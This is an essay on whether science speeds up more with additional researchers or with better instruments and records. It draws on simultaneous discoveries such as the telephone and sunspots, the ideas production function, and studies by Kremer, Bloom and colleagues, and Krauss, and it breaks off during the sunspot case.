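# Does science speed up with more researchers, or with better instruments and records? The evidence from simultaneous discovery

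## The question and the terms it needs

Multiple discovery happens when two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention. Historians and sociologists have collected examples for well over a century, because the pattern bears on what sets the speed of science. The telephone is one of the best-known examples. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell, a speech teacher in Boston, applied to the US Patent Office for a patent on a device for sending speech along a wire. A few hours later, Elisha Gray, a professional inventor of telegraph equipment, submitted a caveat (formal notice of an invention still in development) for a device with the same purpose. Both proposed to turn a voice into a varying electric current by moving a wire up and down in a liquid, so that the resistance of the circuit rose and fell with the sound. *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1981) traces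 both men's work back to a different goal, the multiplex telegraph, which would carry many messages over one wire. Western Union had adopted a two-message system in 1872, and whoever managed more could expect to get rich. Gray thought the telephone so much less important than the multiplex telegraph that he dropped it when his lawyer and his financial backer advised against contesting Bell's application.

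The coincidence has two obvious explanations. Perhaps enough people were looking. The telegraph industry was large, the reward was common knowledge, and two of the people who pursued it arrived at the telephone at the same time. Or the parts may have been ready. The German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz had already built a tuning fork that interrupted an electric current at the pitch of a musical note, and Bell began from that apparatus. Gray's old firm, Western Electric, made and sold liquid rheostats, which vary a circuit's resistance by lowering a metal rod into a liquid. If the parts were what mattered, ten more inventors would mostly have added duplicate patent applications rather than brought the telephone sooner.

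Hounshell's account supports both readings. A German schoolmaster, Johann Reis, built a device in 1861 that reproduced music and voices, and the telegraph trade dismissed it as a curiosity. So some of the parts had been available for fifteen years before anyone with money took up the problem. But one of Gray's own patent attorneys thought the Reis instrument was a toy that worked only with careful handling, which is roughly what one would expect if the parts were not ready in 1861. Independence is also a matter of degree in a case like this, because the two inventors knew of each other. Bell heard about Gray's experiments with musical tones in the spring of 1874 and at once worked faster, and by 1875 each man suspected the other of spying. People have speculated ever since about how the passage on liquids got into Bell's patent application.

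There are three general answers. The first is that the speed of science depends on the number of researchers, so a problem is solved sooner when more people work on it. The second is that it depends on instruments and records. In this view, solutions come when tools and accumulated knowledge allow, and extra researchers mostly make the same discoveries at the same time. The third is that whichever is scarcer limits the speed, so extra researchers help a field with idle equipment and unread data, while better equipment helps a field with idle researchers.

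The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools accumulate and an appreciable number of investigators turn to the problem. Taken literally, this requires both conditions, so his position is closest to the view that the scarcer input sets the pace of discovery. Many other writers are less careful and take multiple discovery as evidence for tools and knowledge alone.

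### Multiples, singletons, instruments and records

Merton called independent discoveries of the same thing *multiples*. A multiple is *simultaneous* if the discoveries come close together in time, and a *rediscovery* if someone makes the discovery long after another person did, without knowing of the earlier work. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English natural philosopher, left many discoveries that nobody knew about after his death, and other people made them again. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog at the University of Turku, takes that example from a 1961 paper by Merton, along with his definition of *singletons* as discoveries "made only once in the history of science". A discovery made by a single team of any size is also a singleton.

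Singletons are hard to identify because an apparent singleton may be a *forestalled multiple*, a discovery that others would have made had they not learned of it first and stopped. If Bell's patent had appeared a month earlier, for example, Gray might never have drawn up his caveat, and historians would have credited the telephone to one inventor.

Deciding whether two people made "the same discovery" also takes judgement. In Gray's sketch, the resistance depended on the gap between the tip of a needle and an electrode at the bottom of the liquid, while in Bell's it depended on how much of a wedge-shaped needle was below the surface. Hounshell treats the two as one invention, but a lawyer defending a client could argue that they were two.

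*Instruments* are the physical and computational tools of research: Helmholtz's tuning fork, a telescope, a cluster of computers. *Records* are documentation in a wide sense, i.e. journals, archives, databases and specimen collections, plus the means of finding what they hold. Finding things can be the hard part. Bell worked out a theory of vowel tones and learned only from a British phonetician, Alexander Ellis, that Helmholtz had already published it in a well-known book. (So Bell had one rediscovery behind him before he got to the telephone.)

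### Measuring progress

Asking whether more researchers speed up science requires a number for progress, and all the usual numbers have something wrong with them.

Papers are easy to count, but a paper count is close to a count of researchers' activity, so it rises almost automatically with headcount. Two teams that make the same discovery publish two papers, so a field that doubled its staff and gained only duplicate discoveries would seem to have doubled its progress. Patent counts have a similar problem. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that economists have used patents to measure both the effort going into research and the ideas coming out, and that a change in patent law can change the number of patents without any change in research.

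Citations at least give more weight to papers that other people use. But they also depend on headcount, because more later authors can produce more citations, and on how famous the cited author is. Merton called the bias towards the already famous "the Matthew effect" and described it as a pattern in the "misallocation of credit" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Robert King Merton Quotes*). In a multiple, the better-known discoverer can collect most of the citations.

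Measuring progress by a technical quantity, such as the density of transistors on a computer chip, avoids much of this, since discovering the same improvement twice does not make the chip denser. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) use such quantities to calculate *research productivity*, the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers. They find that the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

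The next difficulty is deciding which researchers to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it and nobody could assemble a data series for all the relevant research. Erdil and colleagues quote the passage explaining this. The choice of whom to count matters a lot for a new field. For example, the number of people building the best chess programs can grow much faster than the number working on game-playing programs in general, simply because it starts from a lower base.

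Whether research productivity has fallen also depends on the scale used to measure output. For chips, the reported fall is in percentage growth per researcher. Counted in transistors, output per researcher has risen, because the twentieth doubling adds about half a million times as many transistors as the first, while staff grew only eighteenfold. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a note on an earlier draft of the chip study, grants that ideas are getting harder to find on the percentage scale but asks why that scale should be the benchmark. Erdil and colleagues partly answer this by recommending whichever scale makes exponentially growing effort eventually lead to exponentially growing output. That is a sensible convention for fitting an equation, but it hardly settles whether science has become less fruitful in any deeper sense.

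Total factor productivity is the growth in a whole economy's output that remains after economists subtract the contributions of labour and capital, so it includes every error in estimating those contributions. Erdil and colleagues give the example of China after 1978. One estimate, based on official figures for 1978 to 2004, puts productivity growth at 3.6 per cent a year. Another, which starts from a higher figure for Chinese output in 1978, puts it at about zero.

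### The ideas production function

Economists relate researchers to progress with an equation called the ideas production function, in a version that goes back to the growth economist Charles Jones in 1995. With the letters that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses, it reads:

**growth of A = a · S^λ · A^(−β)**

- **A** is the existing level of knowledge or technology. "Growth of A" is its proportional growth, in per cent per year, and this is what "the rate of progress" means from here on.
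- **S** is research effort, usually the number of researchers.
- **a** is a constant that converts effort into growth.
- **λ** (lambda), the returns to researcher numbers, is the percentage rise in the rate of progress when research effort rises by one per cent at a given moment.
- **β** (beta), rising difficulty, is how quickly further progress gets harder as knowledge accumulates. At β = 1, every doubling of A halves the growth that a given number of researchers can produce.

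Suppose S rises a hundredfold overnight. If λ = 1, the rate of progress also rises a hundredfold. If λ = 0.5, it rises tenfold, since 10 is the square root of 100. If λ = 0, the rate stays the same, which is the extreme version of the answer "instruments and records govern".

Duplication is one reason λ might be below 1, because some of the new researchers find what their colleagues were about to find anyway. Another is limited *parallelizability*. Parallelizability is the extent to which researchers can split a problem into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and recombine the results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cap λ at 1 and treat any shortfall as a "parallelization penalty". In principle, λ could be above 1 if extra researchers make one another more productive, and some estimates for AI research are above 1.

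The trouble is that ordinary growth data do not pin λ down. If A and S both grow at steady rates, the right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant, so the boost from growing S must exactly offset the drag from growing A. In symbols, λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives

**r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of S)**

and this ratio, r, is all that the two growth rates can reveal. An invented example shows how much it leaves out. Take three fields in which the number of researchers has always grown by 4 per cent a year and technology by 2 per cent, so that r is 0.5 in each. Then multiply the researchers by 100 and let their number go on growing by 4 per cent from the new level.

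| λ | β | r | Rate of progress just after the jump | Time for A to double (35 years without the jump) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 100 times higher | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 times higher | about 5 years |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.5 times higher | 15 years |

The three fields have identical histories before the jump, and in the very long run A ends up ten times higher in each of them than it would otherwise have been. The fields differ in how long this takes, because of their separate values of λ and β rather than the ratio between them.

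Real data deviate from the trend, and in principle these deviations carry information about λ, but in practice they carry little. Erdil and colleagues show that fitting the equation takes at least four observations of A even with no noise, and they report that often no available measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than assuming λ = 0. A bad measure of effort, or a short and noisy series, would produce the same result, so it doesn't show that researchers are useless.

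Instruments make the problem worse because the equation has no separate term for them. Records arguably belong in A, but the effect of better equipment has to go into a, which is supposed to be constant, or else be attributed to the researchers. If a field bought better machines while hiring more people, a statistician who leaves out the machines will overstate what the people did. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, raise this worry about AI research, where staff and *compute* (the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI systems) grew together. They expect this to have pushed estimates of r upwards.

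One repair, by Whitfill and Wu, replaces S in the equation with a combination of researchers' labour and research compute. It adds the elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily one input can replace the other. When the elasticity is close to zero, the scarcer input limits the rate of progress. When it is large, plenty of labour can make up for a shortage of compute. With the right data, one could then measure how far the scarcer input governs progress. The best data would come from *natural experiments*, which are events outside the researchers' control that change one factor, such as the number of colleagues or the access to journals, for some groups and not for others.

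For most of history the gap between λ = 1 and λ = 0.2 made little practical difference, because training a scientist takes many years and nobody could quickly multiply the world's scientists by 100. A program can be copied in moments if there are computers to run the copies. Chan and colleagues, who come from universities, research institutes and AI companies, estimate that a single leading AI developer already has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI systems need no more compute to run than today's. The leading companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues add that, at full automation, the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

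In the simplest model of programs doing all the research on better programs, r also determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. S is proportional to A in this model, because more efficient software allows more automated researchers to run on the same computers. The equation then makes the rate of progress proportional to A^(λ−β). As A grows, this rate rises if λ is larger than β, i.e. if r exceeds 1, and falls if r is below 1. But economists have checked the equation only against growth of a few per cent a year, as Chan and colleagues concede. The simplest model also includes only researchers and knowledge, although copying a program adds researchers without adding chips, microscopes or clinical trials.

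## The case that more researchers bring faster progress

The case for researcher numbers starts from the fact that ideas are *nonrival*, the economists' term for goods that any number of people can use at once. Only one farmer at a time can use a given plough, but any number can use the idea of a plough, and inventing it takes the same effort whether ten people adopt it or ten million. If each person has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, however many other people there are, a larger population will have more ideas, and everyone in it can use all of them.

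Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, takes the point about costs from the economist Kenneth Arrow and from Paul Romer's 1990 paper. He takes the argument that a larger population has more potential inventors from Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon.

The argument does not imply that populous countries should be rich. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but could use technology invented anywhere. So comparing countries that trade with each other and read each other's journals is a poor test of the argument.

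In Romer's model, the rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers, which means λ = 1 and β = 0 in the ideas production function. This fits the twentieth century badly, because the number of researchers rose enormously and the growth rate did not. Charles Jones's 1995 model keeps ideas nonrival but sets β above zero, so each advance makes the next one harder. A one-off increase in researchers then speeds up progress only temporarily, whereas in Romer's model it does so permanently. Steady progress in Jones's model requires a steadily growing number of researchers, and if that number stopped growing, the rate of progress would fall towards zero.

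Neither model determines how large λ is. Kuznets noted that innovation is concentrated in cities and argued that larger populations invent more per person, because people have more contact and can specialise. That would put λ above 1, but duplicated effort lowers it.

### A million years of population figures

Nobody kept research statistics for most of history, so Kremer uses world population to measure both the number of potential inventors and the level of technology. The second use relies on Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows whenever income rises above a certain level, so that better technology eventually supports more people at the same income. If labour accounts for two-thirds of output and land for one-third, a doubling of technology eventually supports eight times as many people, and population grows three times as fast as technology. If technology's growth rate is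 in turn proportional to the number of people, population's growth rate should be proportional to its size.

These are some of the figures in Kremer's series:

| Year | World population (millions) | Growth per year until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
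| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Between 1500 and 1960, population rose about sevenfold and its growth rate about eightfold. Over the whole series, each extra billion people goes with roughly half a percentage point more growth per year. This pattern can't last. The electrical engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve in 1960 and concluded, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer's fuller model avoids that result because technology eventually grows faster than population, so incomes rise and richer parents have fewer children.

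Estimates of prehistoric populations usually multiply the area people inhabited by the density of modern hunter-gatherers. Growth in such a series partly reflects people moving into empty continents, which required no inventions. Random errors, however, bias the data against Kremer's claim that larger populations grow faster. Underestimating the population at one date overstates the growth that follows, which makes small populations seem to grow faster than they did. In some versions of his statistics, the relationship disappears for long periods, including the centuries after the Roman empire began to decline. Average growth over longer periods still rose before industrialization, from 0.037 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.073 per cent between AD 1 and 1600.

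I think the bigger problem is what the pattern would prove even if every figure were right.

 

Kremer says himself that the population data alone do not separate λ from β. With land's share at one-third, all they require is that

**λ − β/3 ≈ 1**

This holds if λ = 1 and β = 0, as in Romer's model. It also holds if λ = 0 and β = −3, which would mean that extra people contribute nothing and each discovery makes later ones easier. This is an extreme form of the view that accumulated knowledge determines the rate of progress. Kremer rejects it because, with β = −3, doubling technology would raise the rate of progress eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such acceleration. He concedes that β could have been −3 for most of history and changed recently, but finds this less plausible than a model in which research needs people.

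To get separate values for λ and β, Kremer adds an assumption about modern growth. If productivity grows by 2 per cent a year and population by 1 per cent, then λ/β = 2. Combined with the equation above, this gives λ = 6/5 and β = 3/5. This estimate of λ is high, but it is fragile because it uses population growth as the growth of research effort, and the number of researchers has grown much faster than population. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, report a λ/β of about 1/3 from the work of Bloom and colleagues, who measured research effort directly. If λ = β/3, the left-hand side of Kremer's equation is zero for any β, so no values satisfy both the equation and this ratio. Perhaps farmers who improved their ploughs and full-time chemists should not be counted in the same series.

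### Regions cut off after the ice age

Kremer's other test avoids the problem of ideas crossing borders. When the ice caps melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges that had joined the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, and nearly ended contact between them. If the regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more people and should have advanced faster.

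By 1500 the regions ranked in technology as predicted. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars. The people of mainland Australia were hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers, and the Tasmanians had neither. On Flinders Island, with about 680 square kilometres of land, the last inhabitants had died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if population had no effect, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four regions that still had inhabitants, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

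Those odds only compare the theory with chance. A large landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which would produce much the same ranking without any effect of inventor numbers. The model does less well on quantities. Kremer chose the strength of the population effect so that the Old World came out right, and then calculated the others:

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² in the model |
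|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The Americas had more than six times the population density that the model predicts. The population effect needed to fit the Old World is also about six times as strong as the one in the world population series. Kremer suggests several possible causes of these mismatches, including differences in land quality and errors in the starting population, but acknowledges that the simple equation may be wrong.

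Tasmania is an awkward case for a theory about invention, because archaeological evidence shows that the Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the ability. Discover's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* describes a 2004 model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who concluded that the population had at some point become too small to pass on complex skills. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* puts more stress on isolation, which left the Tasmanians with nobody to relearn a skill from. On either account, numbers mattered because people without writing have to keep their knowledge in memory, so losing people meant losing records as well as inventors. A country with libraries could lose half its population and still know how to make bone tools, so Tasmania is weak evidence about what extra researchers would do for such a country.

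### Chips, drugs and crops

A more direct approach, possible with modern data, is to track research productivity one field at a time. Bloom and colleagues do this using an "effective" number of researchers, which is spending on research and development (R&D) divided by the wage of a highly educated worker.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, which according to Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* has held for half a century. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) measures the research effort behind it from the R&D spending of more than 35 companies. Its broader measure counts all the spending of specialists such as Intel, but only part of the spending of conglomerates such as IBM, based on the share of each company's patents that concerned semiconductors. By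 this measure, research effort has risen eighteenfold since the early 1970s, or nearly 7 per cent a year, while the number of transistors kept doubling at a steady pace.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and the mid-2010s, while approvals showed little trend for most of that time. Approvals per researcher fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007 and then partly recovered, so the overall fall by 2014 was fivefold. The count gives equal weight to minor and major drugs, which is one reason Bloom and colleagues prefer to study particular diseases.

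Crop yields are harder to misread, since a bushel is a bushel. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. For corn, research productivity fell by 8.9 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009 if one counts only research on the seeds themselves, and by 5.2 per cent if one adds research on crop protection. Cotton is an exception. With crop protection included, its research productivity *rose* by 2.3 per cent a year. (These figures come from a check in which Bloom and colleagues assumed faster growth in researchers' wages than in their main results, which makes the declines smaller.)

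These findings can be used as evidence that researchers matter, even though eighteen times as many of them produced no acceleration. The argument is that each doubling was harder than the last, and chips stayed on schedule only because companies kept hiring. If λ = 1, the workforce of the early 1970s would have needed about 36 years to achieve the doubling that its successors achieved in two.

According to the OECD, the dispute about these results is mainly about the choice of metric. The estimates of β show in which fields it matters whether one counts percentage or absolute gains. If λ = 1, a fixed research staff adds the same absolute amount to a technology every year when β is 1, a growing amount when β is below 1, and a shrinking amount when β is above 1. In the same wage check, β is 0.2 for chips, so they have become harder to improve only in percentage terms. But β is about 2.5 for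 the American economy as a whole and 3.8 or 6.4 for corn, so even the absolute gains from a fixed research effort shrink over time in those cases.

### A sudden jump in researchers

All these values of β depend on setting λ to 1. In slides on the study, Bloom and colleagues defend this choice partly by saying there is "no consensus on the right value of λ". They add that a statement such as "research effort must double every so many years to keep growth constant" stays true for any λ. That is correct, but the effect of a sudden increase in researchers still depends on λ.

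The number of chip researchers has grown about a fifth as fast as chip density, so λ/β is about 5. This history is consistent with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, or with λ = 0.1 and β = 0.02. Suppose that the number of chip researchers rises tenfold overnight and then grows at its old rate, and that there is no physical limit on the size of transistors.

| λ | β | Rate of progress just after the jump | Time to the next doubling | Doublings in the first ten years |
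|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | – | unchanged | 24 months | 5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 10 times higher | under 3 months | 17 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.2 times higher | 8 months | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.3 times higher | 19 months | 6 |

In all three cases, density in the very long run is 100,000 times higher than it would have been without the jump. With λ = 0.1 that takes centuries, so someone planning for the next decade could reasonably say the extra researchers would hardly help.

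In their September 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek still describe the two numbers as difficult to disentangle. They also discuss models in which λ varies. If some experiments have to wait for the results of others, the rate of progress may approach a ceiling as researchers are added. Each new hire would then help less as a field grew, and would hardly help at all in a crowded one. A λ measured while staff grew by a few per cent a year would therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a tenfold increase. Dismissals and migrations of scientists offer a better chance of measuring λ because they change the number of researchers abruptly.

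The growth of instruments and records also complicates the chip evidence, because chip engineers in 2014 had far better computers than their predecessors in 1971 and four more decades of published results. The usual measure of research effort includes some of the equipment, since R&D budgets pay for machines and materials as well as salaries. An "effective researcher" in these studies is an amount of R&D spending equal to one skilled worker's pay. Bloom and colleagues calculated research effort both with and without the R&D of companies that make chip-making machines, because a machine's price may not reflect its full benefit to the chip maker. The chip data are therefore consistent with better machines producing much of the progress, with people needed to run them.

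### Crowded fields and average ability

Several lines of research suggest that adding people helps less than these models imply, or even does harm. The sociologists Johan Chu and James Evans argued in 2021 that large numbers of new papers push scholars' attention towards work that is already well cited, making it harder for new ideas to enter a field's canon. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor build on this argument in *Could AI slow science?* They point out that the yearly number of papers grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while a scientist can read only so many. They compare the push for more output to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

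If this is right, λ falls as a field grows. Someone who favors adding researchers can reply that the effect depends on the size of each field, and that scientists can start new ones. Narayanan and Kapoor list computer science, molecular biology and climate science among the fields that emerged in the last century or so. Part of the problem is also finding and judging papers. Better records might make this easier, although Narayanan and Kapoor think existing search tools such as Google Scholar have concentrated attention further. Citation patterns are also an indirect measure of technical progress, since corn yields can rise while agronomists keep citing the same old papers.

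Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in 2023 that papers and patents have become less *disruptive*. By their measure, a work is disruptive if the later papers that cite it do not also cite its sources, on the theory that it has replaced what came before. The disruptive share of output has fallen, but total output has grown so much that the number of breakthroughs is roughly constant, according to Narayanan and Kapoor.

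Critics reply that citation habits have changed. If reference lists are now longer, for example, they are more likely to include both a paper and its predecessors, which lowers the score without any change in the science. The measure also classes AlphaFold, the AI system for predicting protein structures, as non-disruptive, which is hard to reconcile with its developers' Nobel Prize. Even if one accepts the measure, the result is ambiguous in the same way as the chip data. A constant number of breakthroughs from a growing number of scientists could mean either that extra scientists add nothing (λ near 0) or that they add a lot but breakthroughs have become harder to make (a high β).

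Evidence from Nobel prizes is also inconclusive. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a calculation by Matt Clancy that 90 per cent of the discoveries honoured in 1970 had appeared within the previous twenty years, compared with 50 per cent in 2015. They read this as evidence that major discoveries have become rarer or that recognition takes longer. But the number of prizes is fixed, so a growing supply of discoveries would also lengthen the wait for a prize.

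Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* raises the possibility that scientists have become worse at finding ideas, rather than ideas becoming harder to find. The equation would attribute such a decline to rising difficulty, which affects the estimates of λ and β. If bad institutions caused the decline, the true β is lower than the estimate, and reforming them would get more from the same researchers.

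The average researcher may also have become less able. Trammell and Korinek report 2024 work by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that this happened as research drew in a larger share of the population. If so, headcount overstates the growth of effective research effort. After correcting for this selection effect, Ekerdt and Wu estimate λ/β at about 3/5 instead of 1/3, which implies that effective effort grew about five-ninths as fast as in the uncorrected figures.

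Bloom and colleagues have a partial answer, because they measure spending and a less able researcher usually costs less. But they divide that spending by the average earnings of graduates, which also reflect lower average talent if more people go to college. They try to correct for this with the wage check described above, which implies a ratio of about 0.4 for the whole economy, between the other two estimates.

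The correction makes ordinary hiring look worse, because the next recruit is likely to be less able than the average researcher already at work. Adding researchers of constant ability looks better, however, since returns declined partly because recruits became less able. Trammell and Korinek note that copies of the most capable AI models would avoid this decline in ability. The correction still changes only the ratio, so it gives no separate value of λ for human researchers or for copies.

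## The case that instruments and records set the pace

The chip figures don't separate the engineers' contribution to progress from that of their machines. Several historians and scientists would credit the machines, in other fields as well as in chips. They argue that scientists have usually found most of what their present instruments can show them, so discoveries come in a burst after somebody builds a better one. A similar argument about records is that much of what a field needs is already in print, but the field can't progress until someone can find it. If either argument is right, λ is low, and changes in a, the supposed constant, explain most of the changes in speed.

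### New tools and new sciences

Derek de Solla Price, a Yale historian of science who also devised a well-known chance model of duplicate discoveries, spent much of his career arguing for the importance of instruments. *Scientific tools and Innovation* (2026) credits his 1963 work with the claim that new laboratory techniques often come before theories and shape them, whereas in the textbook order the theory comes first and then the equipment to test it. In 1983, the year he died, Price gave a lecture on the same subject. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *Derek J. de Solla Price*, it was about unsung people "with brains in their fingertips" who often brought about major breakthroughs. One of his favourite examples was Galileo, who used a tube and two lenses to learn things about the sky that Aristotle had not been able to work out by thinking.

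In a talk excerpted by the blogger Matt Rickard, the physicist Freeman Dyson estimated how many scientific revolutions were driven by new tools. He thought Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* had generalised from a single case, the quantum mechanics of the 1920s. Dyson counted about twenty revolutions in the last five hundred years driven by tools, which turn up new things that have to be explained. He counted seven driven by concepts, which explain old things in a new way: those of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein and Freud, plus quantum mechanics.

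Dyson's count of twenty against seven is less decisive than it sounds, because he declined to list the twenty and one of the two he named fits his view poorly. He credited the double helix of 1953 to X-ray diffraction, which Max von Laue had discovered in 1912. Biologists would hardly have needed 41 years if they had only been waiting for the instrument. Some of that time went into improving the technique, and some into learning that DNA was worth photographing. The gap between an instrument and the discovery it made possible is a fair rough test of the view that instruments set the pace. The shorter the gap, the more likely it is that the lack of an instrument had held the discovery back.

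The decade after the Second World War does better on this test. "Four new tools created four new sciences", Dyson (2012) wrote of those years, meaning radio telescopes, microwave spectroscopy, X-ray diffraction of large molecules, and radioactive tracers combined with paper chromatography. Two of them grew partly out of wartime radar. The British physicist John Randall had helped to invent radar's microwave source, and Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease* follows microwaves from there into chemistry and astronomy. (Randall then changed fields and ran the London laboratory where Maurice Wilkins and Rosalind Franklin photographed DNA.)

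Radio astronomy began when Karl Jansky, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, looked for the source of interference on telephone calls. Kellermann (2009), in *The exploration of the unknown*, credits the field's discoveries to people in the right place with powerful new instruments, often ones they had built themselves. The designers of big telescopes hardly ever predicted what the telescopes would become famous for. These cases count against a simple model in which discoveries arrive in proportion to the number of people working on a question, because nobody was working on the question.

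The astrophysicist Martin Harwit used duplicate discoveries to estimate how much was left for new instruments to find. *The Exploration of the Unknown*, a separate paper with the same title as Kellermann's, describes how he compared discoveries made with improved instruments to those that astronomers made again using a quite different kind of instrument. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that optical telescopes have revealed 20 kinds of object and radio telescopes 15, and that 6 kinds are on both lists. Optical telescopes have then found 6 of the 15 radio discoveries, or 40 per cent. If the radio list is a fair sample of everything there is, the 20 optical discoveries are also about 40 per cent of the total. There are then about 50 kinds of object, and astronomers know 29 of them.

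Harwit himself estimated that astronomers had seen perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the major phenomena that light, cosmic rays and similar messengers will ever reveal. If conspicuous objects tend to stand out in every kind of telescope, the two lists overlap too much and the true total is higher. Either way, many discoveries required equipment that astronomers did not yet have.

### Counting the methods behind major discoveries

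*Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) uses a proper sample of 761 major discoveries, where Dyson had listed his from memory. Its author, Alexander Krauss, is a researcher at the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council. Of the 761 discoveries, 533 won Nobel prizes between 1901 and 2022. The other 228, not counting duplicates, come from seven books that list the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries. For each discovery, Krauss recorded from the main publication whether the study collected observations, ran an experiment, tested a hypothesis, and used what he calls a sophisticated method or instrument.

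Observation played a part in 94 per cent of the discoveries, hypothesis testing in 81 per cent and experiment in 75 per cent. All the Nobel discoveries used a sophisticated method or instrument, and Krauss concludes that discovery in modern science requires such tools.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. His category includes mathematics and statistics, so the Nash equilibrium and Roger Penrose's proof about black holes count as uses of a tool, although neither needed equipment beyond something to write on. A result of 100 per cent also doesn't show which input was scarce, since every discovery in the sample needed at least one researcher too.

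His later papers address speed more directly. *Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) reports that 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries, or 28 per cent, were new methods or tools. It picks out ten tools, including the electron microscope, the particle accelerator and PCR (the polymerase chain reaction, a technique for copying DNA), that each led to at least four later Nobel discoveries. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) traces more than 350 fields to new methods and claims that how fast fields open depends mainly on how fast new tools appear. About a quarter of these fields, such as X-ray crystallography and econometrics, are simply the method under another name, so for them the link holds by definition.

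Lucky finds fit the same pattern, according to *Predictable serendipity* (2026), another paper in the series. About one major discovery in six involved a reported moment of luck. But the luck usually came soon after someone first used a new tool, and other researchers with the same tool could have made the same find. In Merton's terms, these lucky singletons would be forestalled multiples. If the claim is true, most of them would have been made only slightly later without the original discoverer.

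The main difficulty is that the sample was chosen from successes. To learn whether new tools cause discoveries, one would also want to know how many new tools led to none, and how often old tools worked just as well when new researchers used them. Krauss notes that unsuccessful methods are seldom published.

A count of ordinary papers avoids this reliance on famous successes. In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) trained a text classifier to recognise papers whose main contribution is a new method and ran it on more than three million articles. The share of such papers rose from about 20 per cent in 1980 to 40 per cent in 2019. Among the most cited one per cent of papers, the share grew by about 0.1 percentage points a year before 1988 and by 3.4 points a year between 1988 and 1991. Krauss and colleagues link the jump to cheap personal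 computers, digital instruments and the early internet.

They conclude that the availability of new methods sets the pace of progress. If so, science should have become noticeably faster when the share of methods papers doubled, but Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell in most of the fields they measured over roughly the same decades. Perhaps the extra methods were minor, or perhaps they prevented a steeper fall. A rising share of methods papers also reflects a change in what researchers work on, so it is hard to treat as evidence for instruments rather than researchers.

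### Sunspots, 1610–1612

Individual cases show the mechanism better than totals do. The telescope became publicly known in the Netherlands in the autumn of 1608, and within three years at least four people in different countries had used one to see sunspots. Thomas Harriot, an English mathematician, drew them in December 1610 but never published. Johannes Fabricius, who had brought telescopes home to East Frisia from his studies in Leiden, saw them in March 1611 and published a short book that summer. Christoph Scheiner, a Jesuit professor in Bavaria, noticed them with a student the same March and published under a pseudonym in January 1612. Galileo said he had shown them to people in Rome in the spring of 1611, and he and Scheiner quarrelled about priority for years.

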